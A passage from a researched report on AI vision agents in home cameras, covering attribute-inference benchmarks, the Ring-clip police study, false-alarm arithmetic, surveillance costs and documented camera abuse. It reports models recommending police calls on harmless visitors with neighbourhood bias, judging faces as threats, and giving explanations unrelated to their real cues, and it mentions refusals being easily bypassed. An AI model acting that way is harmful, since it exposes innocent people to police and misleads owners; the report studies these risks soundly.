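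The researchers describe the models as "superhuman" because the best result for every attribute beat the human average. But the models could and often did answer "unknown", whereas the human participants almost always guessed. GPT-4o mini reached 76.9% accuracy on occupation by answering for only 3.5% of the videos. A fairer comparison also counts the videos for which a model gave no answer. The table makes this comparison for Alibaba's qwen-vl-max, which watched the whole video and answered fairly often. The last column is the product of the two before it.

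| Attribute | Choices | People: % right | Model: % right when it answered | Model: % answered | Model: % right across all videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 67 | 79 | 74 | 59 |
| Age | 6 | 56 | 50 | 81 | 40 |
| Education | 5 | 38 | 36 | 71 | 25 |
| Marital status | 4 | 48 | 67 | 37 | 24 |
| Monthly income | 6 | 23 | 18 | 74 | 14 |
| Location | Free text | 31 | 37 | 74 | 28 |
| Occupation | 22 | 30 | 35 | 76 | 27 |

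Across all videos, people beat this model on everything except location, where they declined to answer a third of the time. Its income guesses were barely better than picking one of the six bands at random. Another Alibaba model, qwen-vl-plus, guessed education, income and occupation for more than 90% of videos and beat people on all three, by at most a little over two percentage points. So these 2025 models were roughly as good as young adults at guessing strangers' circumstances. Neither was very good, but software can guess about every visitor and save the results.

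A model that rarely answers could still be useful to a snooping owner if it answered only when it was likely to be right. However, the models' confidence was not a reliable guide to their accuracy. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received sampled frames, its confidence rose with its accuracy for every attribute. But Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the open-weight model in the group, tended to be wrong about people's occupations more often when it was more confident.

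The researchers repeated the test with one type of object hidden at a time to find out which clues mattered. Hiding people reduced accuracy by about 7 percentage points for occupation, 6 for age and 5 for gender, but made no significant difference for education, marital status, income or location. The models evidently inferred those four from the surroundings. Hiding televisions lowered accuracy on income by 5 points. Hiding mobile phones raised accuracy on location by nearly 9 points, even though the models had cited phones as important evidence. An owner who asks why the software reached a conclusion may therefore get a plausible explanation that has little to do with the real cause.

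Accuracy also depends on the prompt and the distance from the camera. Telling a model to reason step by step raised its accuracy on occupation from 32% to 43%. Average accuracy fell from 44% in close-ups to 37% in long shots, and accuracy on gender fell by about 21 points.

Such conclusions are harder to draw from doorbell footage. People chose which parts of their lives to show in these videos, while a doorbell camera films each visitor for a few seconds against the same front path. The televisions and books that helped the models are inside the house, so an indoor camera reveals more about the family and its guests than a doorbell camera does about a courier.

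*Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) cites research showing that combining clues from several images produces more detailed profiles than a single image does. Working out someone's routine requires even less inference. If the recorder saves a caption each time a neighbour leaves for work, sorting a month of captions by time reveals when their house is usually empty, without a model having to guess anything about the neighbour.

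Inferring location matters less while footage stays with the owner, who knows where the camera is, than when somebody posts a clip online. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in China about such inferences for *Through Their Eyes*. One said that a model had named their street from a photograph of a pigeon. Another said that a model had guessed the right province but the wrong city. These anecdotes are weak evidence of how often models succeed.

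None of the seven attributes in the personal-video benchmark covers health. The closest evidence comes from a different kind of test. *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2025) checked whether models can detect that a picture contains private information. Its taxonomy, based largely on privacy laws, ranges from biometric data, such as faces, and pictures of children down to bystanders in the background. It also covers medical details, identity documents, number plates and the insides of homes. The study tested five open-weight models with 7 to 11 billion parameters on almost 10,000 photographs from three existing collections.

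The best model, Llama 3.2, scored about 26 out of 100 at naming the kinds of private information in a picture, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. On the largest collection, it found 48% of the pictures with medical information and only 2% of those with biometric data. It found 92% of the pictures with people in the background, but it was wrong nine out of ten times it applied this label. When given the taxonomy, Llama 3.2 improved from 61.5 to 78.5 at telling private pictures from safe ones, but DeepSeek-VL fell from 75.7 to 39.4. The researchers didn't test people on the same pictures.

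A model can accurately describe a face or a wheelchair without classifying it as private, so a low score here doesn't protect anyone's privacy. It suggests that an owner couldn't have relied on small models of that generation to leave sensitive details out of captions, though newer ones may be better at this.

### Identifying a person

General vision-language models are poor at recognising faces. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) found that they lag behind specialised software when a task requires high precision. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an equal error rate of about 35% when deciding whether pictures from a set called RFW showed the same person. The equal error rate is the rate at the setting where a system accepts strangers as often as it rejects the right person,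 and random guessing would give 50%. Every model did better on another set with more pictures of each person. A doorbell camera that films the same courier twice a week would also have many pictures of one person.

This weakness gives visitors little protection, because home systems such as Frigate leave face recognition to separate, specialised software.

Other software can follow somebody from one camera to the next when their face isn't clear. In *A Generative AI Integrated Multimodal Framework for Low-Latency Multi-Camera Person Re-Identification*, Fernando, Dombawala and colleagues (2026) match people by combining an embedding of their whole appearance with a detailed description written by a vision-language model, which can include a coat or bag. They add a face embedding when the view is good enough. They tested the system on two standard collections of pedestrians filmed by several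 cameras.

### Should the police be called?

*As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) is the best-known test of how models judge people on doorbell footage, but it is more than two years old. It used 928 clips that Ring owners shared on the company's Neighbors app in 2019. The clips came from the areas around Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York, and each showed one person. Paid annotators labelled what the person did, and 39.4% of the clips showed a theft or an actual or attempted break-in.

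The researchers showed GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet up to ten frames from each clip. They asked whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether the owner should call the police, putting each question to each model three times. Gemini never answered yes to the first question, while GPT-4 did in 0.5% of cases and Claude in 12.3%. Yet Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police about 45% of the time, and GPT-4 about 20%. In one clip, a person stood at a door looking through papers. GPT-4 found no crime but recommended calling the police in case the person was stealing mail.

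The models often recommended calling the police about clips that showed no crime. GPT-4 did so 11.9% of the time, Gemini 38.5% and Claude 43.0%. GPT-4's figure excludes the roughly four in five times it refused to answer the police question. The wording of the prompts may have raised all three rates, since each one described the subject as "an unfamiliar person near someone's home". People also tend to post clips on Neighbors because something worried them, so the sample isn't typical of a doorbell's daily footage.

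Recommendations to call the police varied between neighbourhoods, but not consistently. When a clip showed a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police in 64.7% of cases in mostly white areas and 51.8% elsewhere. When there was no crime, each model did so at similar rates in both kinds of area. After the researchers adjusted for the activity, the time of day, the person's gender and skin tone, and local incomes and housing, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police as the share of white residents rose. The estimated difference between an area with no white residents and an entirely white one was 31 percentage points for GPT-4 and 16 for Gemini. GPT-4's estimate is based on only 257 clips because of its refusals.

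The models were not given the clips' locations, so they must have responded to something in the pictures that varied with the neighbourhood. GPT-4 also mentioned delivery workers more often in white areas, while Gemini used phrases such as "casing the property" more often in other areas. The person's skin tone made no significant difference for GPT-4 or Claude, and Gemini recommended calling the police slightly less often for people with darker skin. A bias test that compared only skin tones would have missed the neighbourhood effect.

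Night had a larger effect than any of this. With the same adjustments, it raised the chance of a police recommendation by 33 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model. All three models would have been much more likely to recommend calling the police about somebody delivering newspapers before dawn than about somebody doing the same thing at noon.

OpenHome, a more recent benchmark by Wang and colleagues, tests whether models can choose what a homeowner should do, including nothing. Gemini 4 Argon chose correctly 89.5% of the time. The best open-weight result was 62.0%, from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small and fairly old model. These results suggest that the best current models would recommend calling the police on fewer harmless visitors. But OpenHome bars answers that depend on appearance, identity or demographic group and doesn't compare neighbourhoods, so it can't show whether the remaining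 mistakes affect some people more than others.

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) examines race in written emergency calls, not in video. It compares how urgently 11 models treated a call when the caller described the suspect as a Black man and when the caller mentioned no race. Three of the five scenarios showed no overall effect. In a scenario where a man followed the caller home at night, seven models gave the call lower urgency in English when the suspect was Black. In another scenario, five models gave it higher urgency.

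Models may show different biases with images than with text. Jain and colleagues cite Fraser and Kiritchenko, who used AI-generated scenes and found that models were more likely to invent weapons when captioning images of Black men. Models have changed so much that the 2024 figures are useful mainly for deciding what to retest, especially neighbourhood and time of day.

### Why most intrusion alarms would be false

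Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a system records 200 events a day, or 73,000 a year, and 1 in 10,000 is a real intrusion. That is about 7.3 intrusions a year, far more than most homes experience. If the system catches 95% of intrusions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless events, it will detect about 7 intrusions a year and raise about 1,460 false alarms.

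It will raise about 7 true alarms (7.3 × 0.95) and about 1,460 false ones (72,993 × 0.02). The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is:

share real = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of events that are intrusions, s is the share of intrusions the system catches, and f is the share of harmless events it flags. With these numbers the result is 0.0047, so about 1 alarm in 211 is a real intrusion. If the home had one intrusion a year instead of seven, about 1 alarm in 1,500 would be real.

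Catching more intrusions barely changes this, since even a perfect score would add less than half a true alarm a year. The false-alarm rate matters much more:

| Harmless events flagged | False alarms a year | True alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,460 | 7 | 1 in 211 |
| 0.1% | 73 | 7 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 7 | 7 | 1 in 2 |

The 2% in this example is optimistic by 2024 standards. In SmartHome-Bench, the best single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, caught 82% of the abnormal clips, and 80% of the clips it flagged were abnormal. The second figure is that high only because more than half of all the clips were abnormal. The published scores imply that the model flagged about a quarter of the normal clips. At that rate, the home in the example would get about 49 false alarms a day. The comparison is rough because the benchmark also treats things like an unattended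 cat outdoors as abnormal. Newer models should also do better.

Combining models helps somewhat. Zhao and colleagues took a majority vote of three models on each clip. When all three agreed, they were right 91.2% of the time. They disagreed on about a third of the clips, and on those the majority was right only 64.0% of the time.

Whether four false alarms a day is too many depends on how they are handled. An owner who checks each one for five seconds would need about two hours a year, which many people would accept to catch a burglar. If the system called the police automatically, the same error rate would send them to the house 1,460 times a year without cause. The false alarms would also be spread unevenly among people, since a neighbour who comes home from a late shift every night could trigger the same mistake repeatedly.

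### Would better models solve the problem?

Better models should reduce false accusations. On the OpenHome questions about intent, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 52.9% right and Gemini 4 Argon got 87.2%. Open-weight models are well behind, but the best of them now almost matches Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score. If they continue to catch up, the software that people run at home will make fewer of the mistakes described above, and its captions will be less likely to describe someone delivering leaflets as searching for unlocked cars.

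However, as Stanley argues, there are reasons to worry about this technology whether it works poorly or well. A better model can collect more information about people and judge them in more situations. Following the order of events helps a model tell whether a visitor took a parcel or left one, and may also help it infer relationships. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the frames of the personal videos, one model's accuracy on marital status fell from 72% to 61%, although it answered for so few videos that the drop could be due to chance.

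Some false alarms also result from missing information that better vision can't supply. The software needs information about who lives in a home to tell whether a dog is playing with a resident or fending off an intruder. Zhao and colleagues suggest recognising familiar faces for this reason. This reduces false alarms about friends and family, but the system has to measure every visitor's face to check whether it is familiar.

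Owners can avoid part of this trade-off. A model that counts people correctly or detects that a visitor put a parcel down prevents mistakes without identifying anybody. But when two people do the same thing and only one of them is supposed to be there, accuracy depends on knowing who they are.

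## How do vision agents change privacy harms and the risk of misuse?

Vision agents change privacy mainly because they can review all of a camera's recordings, which few owners had time to do. Nearly all documented cases of misuse involve ordinary cameras because vision agents are so new, so claims about what further misuse they will enable are mostly predictions.

### The price of attention

*Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (Stanley, 2025) gives a price of 10 cents per hour of video for cloud analysis. At that rate, watching one camera continuously costs $2.40 a day, or $876 a year. Still pictures cost even less. Stanley cites the technologist Simon Willison, who calculated that Google's Gemini could analyse the 68,000 images in his photo library for $1.68.

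A human guard costs far more. American security guards earned a median of $18.28 an hour in 2025, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*, so posting one guard in front of a screen around the clock would cost about $160,000 a year in wages. But guards often watch several screens at once, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Security Guards and Gambling Surveillance Officers*. With 16 screens, the cost falls to about $10,000 per camera, which is still more than ten times Stanley's figure, and nobody can concentrate on 16 screens for a whole shift.

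The price per hour has barely moved since Stanley wrote. Google's *Media resolution* puts a video frame at 70 tokens on the setting it recommends for most footage. In August 2026 Google charged $0.30 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models. At one frame a second, an hour of silent video therefore cost:

3,600 frames × 70 tokens × $0.30 / 1,000,000 = $0.0756

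Sound adds 25 tokens a second and brings the total to 10.3 cents an hour, almost exactly Stanley's figure. A short caption every minute would add about one cent an hour. Google halves its prices for jobs that can wait.

If a motion sensor limits the footage to half an hour of clips a day, the bill falls to about $14 a year. A model run at home has no hourly fee, but it uses electricity. The table is based on a 300-watt graphics card and electricity at 18 cents a kilowatt-hour.

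| Way of watching one camera | Approximate cost per year |
|---|---|
| Guard watching one screen | $160,000 |
| Guard watching 16 screens | $10,000 |
| Cloud model, nonstop, Stanley's 2025 price | $876 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, nonstop, no sound | $662 |
| The same at the half-price rate | $331 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, half an hour of clips a day | $14 |
| Home graphics card, nonstop | $473 |
| Home graphics card, 50 minutes a day | $16 |

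Running a model at home is therefore not much of a bargain for someone who has to buy the card first, but it saves money for people who already own a suitable computer or can share the card among several cameras. More people now own a suitable computer. HRF, a human rights group, quotes Willison's judgement that Qwen3.8-27B "can run on a capable laptop". Running a model at home also involves no usage bill, so no company knows how much watching goes on.

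Google also offers a limited free tier and uses the material people send there to improve its products. A camera owner who chooses this tier gives Google pictures of other people to use for that purpose.

It is also getting cheaper to ask questions about old footage. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that a new Google mode uses up to 88% fewer tokens to analyse video, although the largest saving came on the test where accuracy improved least.

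### The loss of practical obscurity

Much of what people do in public is visible at the time but hard to find out afterwards. American lawyers call this practical obscurity. The US Supreme Court used the phrase in 1989 to describe criminal records that anyone could find, but only by searching courthouses and police stations around the country.

Home footage used to give people similar protection because it took so long to search. Suppose a doorbell records 200 clips a day, each 30 seconds long. Finding every visit that one person made in the past month would mean watching 50 hours of video, which would cost $914 at a guard's wage. With natural-language search, the owner can describe the person in a sentence, such as Stanley's example, "find me a male wearing a purple shirt and carrying a violin case". The search will miss some clips and return some wrong ones, but the owner only has to look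 through a short list.

The camera in this example films nothing that it didn't film before. But nobody has to spend 50 tedious hours going through the footage anymore, and that work was the only thing protecting most visitors' privacy.

Software can also wait for something to happen. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) found a signal inside video models that shows when the evidence needed to answer a question has arrived. The paper tested the signal only on public video collections, but it warns that the signal could also show when a system that watches continuously has seen what it was watching for, and that using it on camera streams of people would raise privacy concerns.

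### Profiles and lasting records

A profile can reveal a secret even if every entry is trivial. For example, a profile of the house opposite might show that a woman in a nurse's tunic visits on Tuesdays and that a child stays every second weekend. Anyone in the street could see these visits, but a record of them suggests that somebody is ill and that a couple has separated.

Repetition also makes up for poor accuracy. If the software detects the nurse on only 70% of her visits, it still has a 94% chance of recording at least four of eight weekly visits, enough to suggest a pattern. But repetition doesn't correct mistakes that recur. If the visitor is really a sister who works in a beauty salon and wears a similar tunic, the software may mistake her for a nurse every Tuesday, and the record will look just as convincing.

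For *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 17 people, eight of whom feared that models would help somebody identify and expose them. One reasoned that if AI can work out such information easily, ordinary people can now do it too. The fears concerned videos that people had chosen to post, and the researchers didn't document cases of harm.

Captions can be kept after the video is deleted, so a profile built from them can remain after the reason for making it has gone. In *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, He, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 domestic workers in Britain who had worked around their employers' AI cameras or smart speakers. One came across data that a previous worker had left behind and asked, "If her name is still stored, what about mine?" Her example concerned a smart speaker, but a camera's written log raises the same problem, because the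 employer keeps it and the worker has no way to read or delete it.

### Judging people by vague criteria

The owner of a vision agent can ask for an alert "if someone is behaving suspiciously", to use another of Stanley's examples. The owner hasn't defined suspicious behaviour, so the model classifies behaviour as suspicious based on what it learned in training.

That definition varies from one model to another. In Jain and colleagues' 2024 test on Ring clips, Gemini and Claude gave different kinds of answer about calling the police for 65% of the clips, and GPT-4 and Claude did so for 77%. Each model mostly repeated its own answer when the researchers asked again, so chance can't explain the disagreement. What happened in a clip, the time of day, the person's appearance and the neighbourhood together accounted for 10% to 37% of the variation in a model's answers.

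Some of the patterns were odd. With other factors held constant, Gemini was 32 percentage points more likely to recommend calling the police when someone came to the door and left at once, as couriers often do, than when someone waited there. A theft or break-in raised the chance of that recommendation by only 23 to 30 points.

*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested newer models on 1,505 photographs of faces. Some questions were about things a face can't reveal, such as whether the person is a threat, and the correct answer was "cannot tell". Llama 3.2 Vision made a judgement anyway 99% of the time, Qwen3-VL 32% and Ovis2.5 5%. Qwen3-VL's predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, did so 13% of the time, so newer models aren't always more careful. All of these models are small enough to run at home.

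Khazaie and colleagues also show why an audit that only compares demographic groups can mislead. Llama 3.2 Vision had the smallest gap between groups on these questions because it judged nearly everyone. The test used faces cropped from their surroundings, so its percentages don't predict how often a model on a doorbell camera would make the same mistake.

Some evidence points the other way. Domingos, Pereira and colleagues (2025) report in *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* that models tend to treat surveillance footage as normal and often miss crimes. When they made a system more inclined to suspect crime, its detection score on low-resolution footage rose by 11.8 points on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

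The wording of the questions may explain why the two results differ. In the Ring test, asking about the police produced far more positive answers than asking about a crime. Wording can make the same model more or less likely to raise an alarm, and in a home system the owner writes the question.

### Acting for the camera

People behave differently when they think somebody may be watching. Visitors can't tell what a camera's software does, so a cautious visitor would assume the worst.

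The best evidence that AI cameras have this effect comes from the domestic workers. One told He and colleagues, "You start to act for the camera, not for yourself." The same worker said that an AI camera, unlike an ordinary one, "feels like it's watching what kind of person I am." Some workers worried that their employers would use the camera's alerts to measure performance, for example by checking how quickly a nanny responded after the software detected crying. Others expected that resting or stepping out of the frame would look like laziness.

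He and colleagues relied on workers' accounts and didn't interview employers or inspect the devices. Their study therefore shows how the cameras made these workers feel and behave, but not how often employers used the logs against them.

The effect probably depends on what the watcher can do to the person being watched. A courier who spends ten seconds at a door has less to fear than a live-in nanny whose visa depends on the job. Women in Kabul are an extreme case. HRF reports that the Taliban have installed more than 90,000 cameras there and can punish a woman for going out without a male guardian. A doorbell owner has nothing like that state power.

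### Can footage of a public pavement violate privacy?

According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, people have privacy when information about them moves in ways that fit the setting it came from, even if it isn't secret. A patient expects a doctor to discuss test results with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer. Nissenbaum set out this theory, called contextual integrity, in a 2004 article and in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). It was her answer to the argument, often made by camera owners, that people on a pavement have no privacy to lose because anyone can see them.

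Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five things: whom it concerns, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it moves. If a new practice changes one of these in a way that breaks the norms of the setting, it may violate privacy even if the information was not secret.

| Element | A neighbour notices a visitor | A vision agent records a visitor |
|---|---|---|
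| Person concerned | The visitor | The visitor |
| Sender | The visitor, by walking past | The owner's camera and software |
| Recipient | One neighbour | The owner, and anyone who gets the log later |
| Information | A face and a coat, soon forgotten | Time, appearance, companions and perhaps a name |
| Terms | The visitor can look back | The visitor gets no notice, and the record has no end date |

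The domestic workers drew similar distinctions without using the theory. Many accepted cameras that kept the house safe or showed they did their job well, but many objected that an employer might post the footage on TikTok. The footage would be the same in both cases, so their objection must have been to the new audience and purpose.

For Nissenbaum, a new flow of information that breaks with custom can be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did, as an alert about a parcel arguably does. The theory's weak point is that norms follow habits. If every door on the street has a camera that keeps a log, people may come to expect it, and a critic can then no longer appeal to custom. Nissenbaum recognises this and asks whether a practice serves the values behind the norms, but neighbours can disagree about those values too.

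### The case for processing footage at home

Anyone who is going to own a camera anyway has strong reasons to keep its footage in the house. A company that stores video from thousands of buildings is a single target for thieves. In 2021 hackers got into about 150,000 cameras made by the American firm Verkada, including some in hospitals and schools. According to The Star's *120,000 home cameras were hacked for sexual videos, South Korean police say* (2025), Verkada later agreed to pay nearly $3 million in penalties. Central storage also exposes footage to employees, as happened at Ring, and to legal demands that cover many customers at once.

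If each home keeps its own footage, a thief has to break into homes one at a time, and police have to approach each owner. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Local AI Governance*, points out that nobody can monitor a locally run model without hacking into the computer. The owner is also safe from a provider that raises its prices, changes its terms or shuts down the service. Visitors benefit too, because fewer organisations hold their picture.

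Better descriptions can reduce how much footage people watch. An owner who reads "cat on the wall" has no reason to open the clip, and one who reads "courier left a parcel" is less likely to post a worried message about a stranger. It is unclear how much this helps in ordinary homes, since that depends on the errors the software makes.

Zhang and colleagues mention Life-Tags, an experimental system that stores concepts and tags instead of images. A household that kept the words "parcel, 14:10" and deleted the video at once would hold less information about the courier than a traditional video doorbell does. The owner therefore decides whether the same technology produces a very small record or a very large one.

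Vision agents can offer some people more than convenience. A blind person can learn who is at the door without asking a stranger, and a deaf person can read an alert that somebody is knocking. A carer can check that an elderly parent has got up without watching live video of the bedroom. One worker in the British study had set up a camera in a parent's home for this kind of care, placed it away from private areas and left it on standby until it detected someone. Several workers in the study valued cameras at work because footage could settle a dispute in their favour.

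The case for local processing is strongest when the threat comes from outside the home, because it keeps footage away from companies and makes mass theft harder. Local processing does nothing to protect the person filmed from the camera's owner, and much of the documented abuse of home cameras starts with somebody who has a valid password.

### Partners and relatives

The most detailed research on misuse concerns partner abuse. *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with three survivors and 17 people who support survivors, all in the United States. The interviews covered 39 cases of abuse through connected devices. Thirteen of the 20 participants described hidden cameras, and 11 described cameras that the victim knew about, often bought for a good reason such as keeping an eye on a child. Four described abusers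 who had moved out but could still use the cameras. The sample is too small, and too concentrated in the Midwest, to show how common such abuse is.

Five of the 20 described abusers who tracked their partner's movements through the activity records of alarms, garage doors and motion-activated lights. These records contained no pictures, but the times a door opened were enough to work out when somebody left and came home. Captions would add who came to the house, how long they stayed and what they carried. An abuser with a vision agent could get all this by asking a question instead of going through clips. This is a prediction, but the products already have the abilities it requires.

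Victims usually begin to suspect a device because their partner knows something they shouldn't, but proof is much harder to get. One survivor checked a shared Ring doorbell's settings and found that her partner's phone still had access, although he had denied it. The doorbell logged live viewing, but he could have deleted the entries. A partner who reads an agent's captions of the footage may never open the live view, so an agent could leave victims with even less evidence.

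Abusers don't need special equipment for this. In a separate study, Stephenson, Almansoori and Emami-Naeini identified 32 kinds of device that people had used against partners, and named one of their four patterns of abuse "Intended Use". Special equipment is also easy to buy. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) cites a survey of online shops in which Ceccio and colleagues found more than 2,000 devices suitable for spying on a partner, many openly advertised for that purpose.

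Control can also be unequal in families where nobody means any harm. One of the British domestic workers said that her father had bought the family's camera and that only he could manage, delete or share its recordings.

A locally run model helps a victim only if the abuser moves out and has no remote access to the recorder. He then loses the footage, whereas a cloud account would still work from his new address. But if he still lives there and runs the recorder, no company can cut off his access. The victim can unplug it, as many survivors studied by Stephenson and colleagues did with their devices, but the researchers warn that resisting this way can lead to more abuse.

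### Neighbours, employers and landlords

There is less evidence about hostile neighbours. The largest source is Ring's Neighbors app. Jain and colleagues drew on a collection of 519,027 videos that owners had shared there between 2016 and 2020, each with a location accurate to the nearest street corner. They cite earlier research showing that posts on the app can disproportionately present people of colour as criminal or suspicious.

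Each of those owners had to notice a clip and decide to share it, but an agent could pick out the clips for them. If an owner were quarreling with a neighbor about parking or noise, an agent could record every arrival at the neighbor's house for months, at almost no cost and with no further attention from the owner.

Employers have more power, and the documented cases are worse. One live-in nanny told He and colleagues that there had been a camera in her bedroom. She also described an employer who saw on camera that a colleague was using her phone, slapped the colleague and demanded to check the phone. When the employer later demanded the nanny's own phone, she handed it over immediately. Other workers complained that their contracts mentioned only "CCTV" or "security systems", terms vague enough that they could cover AI features. Some felt unable to object because the agencies that placed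 them could refuse them further work.

That employer had to be looking at the right moment, but software can watch all day. Stanley expects automated monitoring of nearly every rule that can be enforced by watching, unless the law intervenes. A landlord with a hallway camera could, for example, ask which tenants have pets or regular overnight guests. This too is a prediction, and asking would be a far smaller step than installing the camera was.

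### Intruders

In late November 2025, South Korean police said they had caught four people who had hacked about 120,000 internet-connected cameras. The cameras were in homes, businesses, hospitals and saunas, and the suspects used the footage to make sexually exploitative videos. The Star reports that the four worked separately. They got in because owners had chosen weak passwords, such as repeated characters or numbers in sequence. Police couldn't say how many victims there were.

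Asia Business Daily's *120,000 IP Cameras Hacked and Footage Sold* (2025) reports that one suspect hacked about 63,000 cameras and produced 545 videos, which sold for virtual assets worth about 35 million won. Police blamed weak passwords, not AI. The suspect produced about one video for every 116 cameras. Many of the cameras presumably showed nothing he or she could sell, but labour must also have been a limit, because someone had to review and edit the footage. If intruders begin to use software that searches video by description, the labour required will no longer protect most of the households whose cameras are hacked.

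Local processing wouldn't have prevented these break-ins, because the suspects attacked individual cameras. It could make a break-in more damaging if the recorder holds a written log of captions. At an upload speed of 20 megabits a second, an intruder could copy a year of captions from one camera in nine seconds. Copying a year of continuous video would take about five weeks, and the owner might notice the slow connection.

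South Korea's government is considering a rule that would stop home cameras from working until the owner sets a complex username and password. The rule would help whether the footage stays at home or goes to a company.

### Groups that pool their cameras

One doorbell camera covers a few metres of street, but owners who combine their footage can follow somebody across a neighbourhood. Project NOLA, a non-profit in New Orleans, already runs a network that includes privately owned cameras.

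A group doesn't need many members. Suppose 27% of homes have a video doorbell and a quarter of those owners join, so that about 7% of all homes take part. If the members are scattered at random, somebody who walks past 40 homes has a 94% chance of passing at least one of them. The calculation is:

1 − (1 − 0.0675)^40 = 0.94

Incompatible equipment has held such groups back, and organisers now hope AI will solve this problem. HRF reports that police in the Indian state of Gujarat plan a hackathon to connect 80,000 cameras that run on different systems. Those cameras belong to the authorities, but neighbours with different brands of doorbell camera face the same problem.

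Pooling can also spread a vague judgement over a wide area. The ACLU warned in July 2025 that Flock, whose customers include homeowners' associations, was using AI to report "suspicious" patterns of movement to police. In an informal group, one household could label a man a thief and pass the label to everyone else. To correct a wrong label, he would have to find every member who had a copy, and he probably wouldn't know the group existed.

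### What local running removes and what it leaves

Keeping the model and the footage at home helps against some of these people much more than others.

| Possible misuser | What local running removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Partner or relative | Viewing through a cloud account after moving out, if the recorder has no remote access | Full control for whoever runs the recorder |
| Neighbour | Nothing | Any alert or log that the owner wants |
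| Employer or landlord | The camera company's copy of the footage | The employer's or landlord's own copy |
| Intruder | A single break-in that exposes every customer | Weak passwords, and perhaps a searchable log |
| Group of owners | Nothing, once members share their footage | Copies in many homes, which nobody can delete all at once |

Running a model locally also removes the company's control over how it is used. Sokhansanj notes that cloud providers can monitor how people use a model and enforce limits on that use, while people who run a model themselves can remove those limits. Ring screens search queries, but a home recorder does so only if its owner wants it to.

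These limits were never very strong. Jain and colleagues thought that a developer could easily bypass GPT-4's refusals in the Ring test. Refusals also don't catch ordinary requests made with bad motives. A worried parent and a violent husband could both ask "When did she get home?", and a company's filter couldn't distinguish them from the words alone.

The loss of usage records may be more serious. A cloud provider's logs could show that a man had searched for his former wife 400 times in a month, and a court could order the company to produce those logs. If he runs the model himself, he can delete the logs from his own computer. Sokhansanj notes that misuse of local AI is hard to trace for this reason, and that researchers must extrapolate from what they know about other systems. The shortage of documented cases involving locally run agents is therefore weak evidence that people aren't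 misusing them.

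## What does the record of consumer camera companies show?

Much more is known about camera companies than about owners who run their own models, because regulators, researchers and journalists have investigated the companies for years. What a company does after the sale matters as much as what it promised before it. Most cameras receive software updates, so the company can change a default setting or find a new use for the footage long after the camera is installed. Most of the evidence concerns Ring, but the market leader also attracts the most scrutiny, so this doesn't show that Ring is the worst of these companies.

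### Who could watch Ring's videos

In May 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Ring over its handling of customers' footage. Ring's owner, Amazon, settled but denied that Ring had broken the law, so no court has tested the allegations. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could open any customer's videos until September 2017, whether or not their work required it. The FTC also alleged that Ring stored the videos unencrypted and, until July 2017, did nothing to stop staff from downloading and sharing them.

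Between June and August 2017, one Ring employee watched thousands of recordings from at least 81 women's cameras. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom" and "Spy Cam", and often watched for an hour or more a day. Ring's systems didn't detect him, but a female colleague noticed and reported him. Her supervisor at first told her it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts, and took the report further only after noticing that the man was watching "pretty girls". Ring then dismissed him.

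Ring restricted access in stages over the next year and a half. In September 2017 it required customer service agents to get the customer's consent, but hundreds of other employees and contractors could still watch everything. In January 2018 another man looked up a female colleague by her email address and watched her recordings. The next month, Ring limited engineers to videos they had a business need to see. The FTC says that Ring was improving its security at the time to appeal to potential buyers, and Amazon bought the company that month. In February 2019 Ring began requiring most staff to get a customer's consent before opening a private video.

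That same month, Ring (2019) told the public that it "does not view or share" videos that customers haven't posted, unless they give permission or the law requires it. If the complaint is right, this would have been false a few weeks earlier, when an engineer with a business reason could still open private videos without permission. Customers couldn't have known how new the rule was. The rule also didn't end the problem, according to a whistleblower who told Ring in 2020 that an employee had given people Ring devices and secretly watched their videos until he left in September 2019.

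Nobody knows how often staff misused their access. The FTC says that Ring lacked basic measures to detect misuse before February 2019 and learned of the known cases only because people reported them. The FTC thinks many more cases very likely went unnoticed.

Some Ring staff watched customers' videos as part of their jobs, labelling people and objects to train the company's recognition algorithms. Until December 2017, Ring disclosed in its terms that it used recordings to improve its products, but not that employees and contractors could review every recording. Ring then described this review in its privacy policy and counted a ticked box as consent. From early 2018 it used only videos that people had posted publicly and videos from staff, friends and relatives who had agreed in writing.

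### How outsiders got in

The complaint also covers attacks from outside the company. Attackers took usernames and passwords stolen from other websites and tried them on Ring accounts, a method called credential stuffing. They also used software to guess passwords. Between January 2019 and March 2020, they broke into the accounts of about 55,000 American customers.

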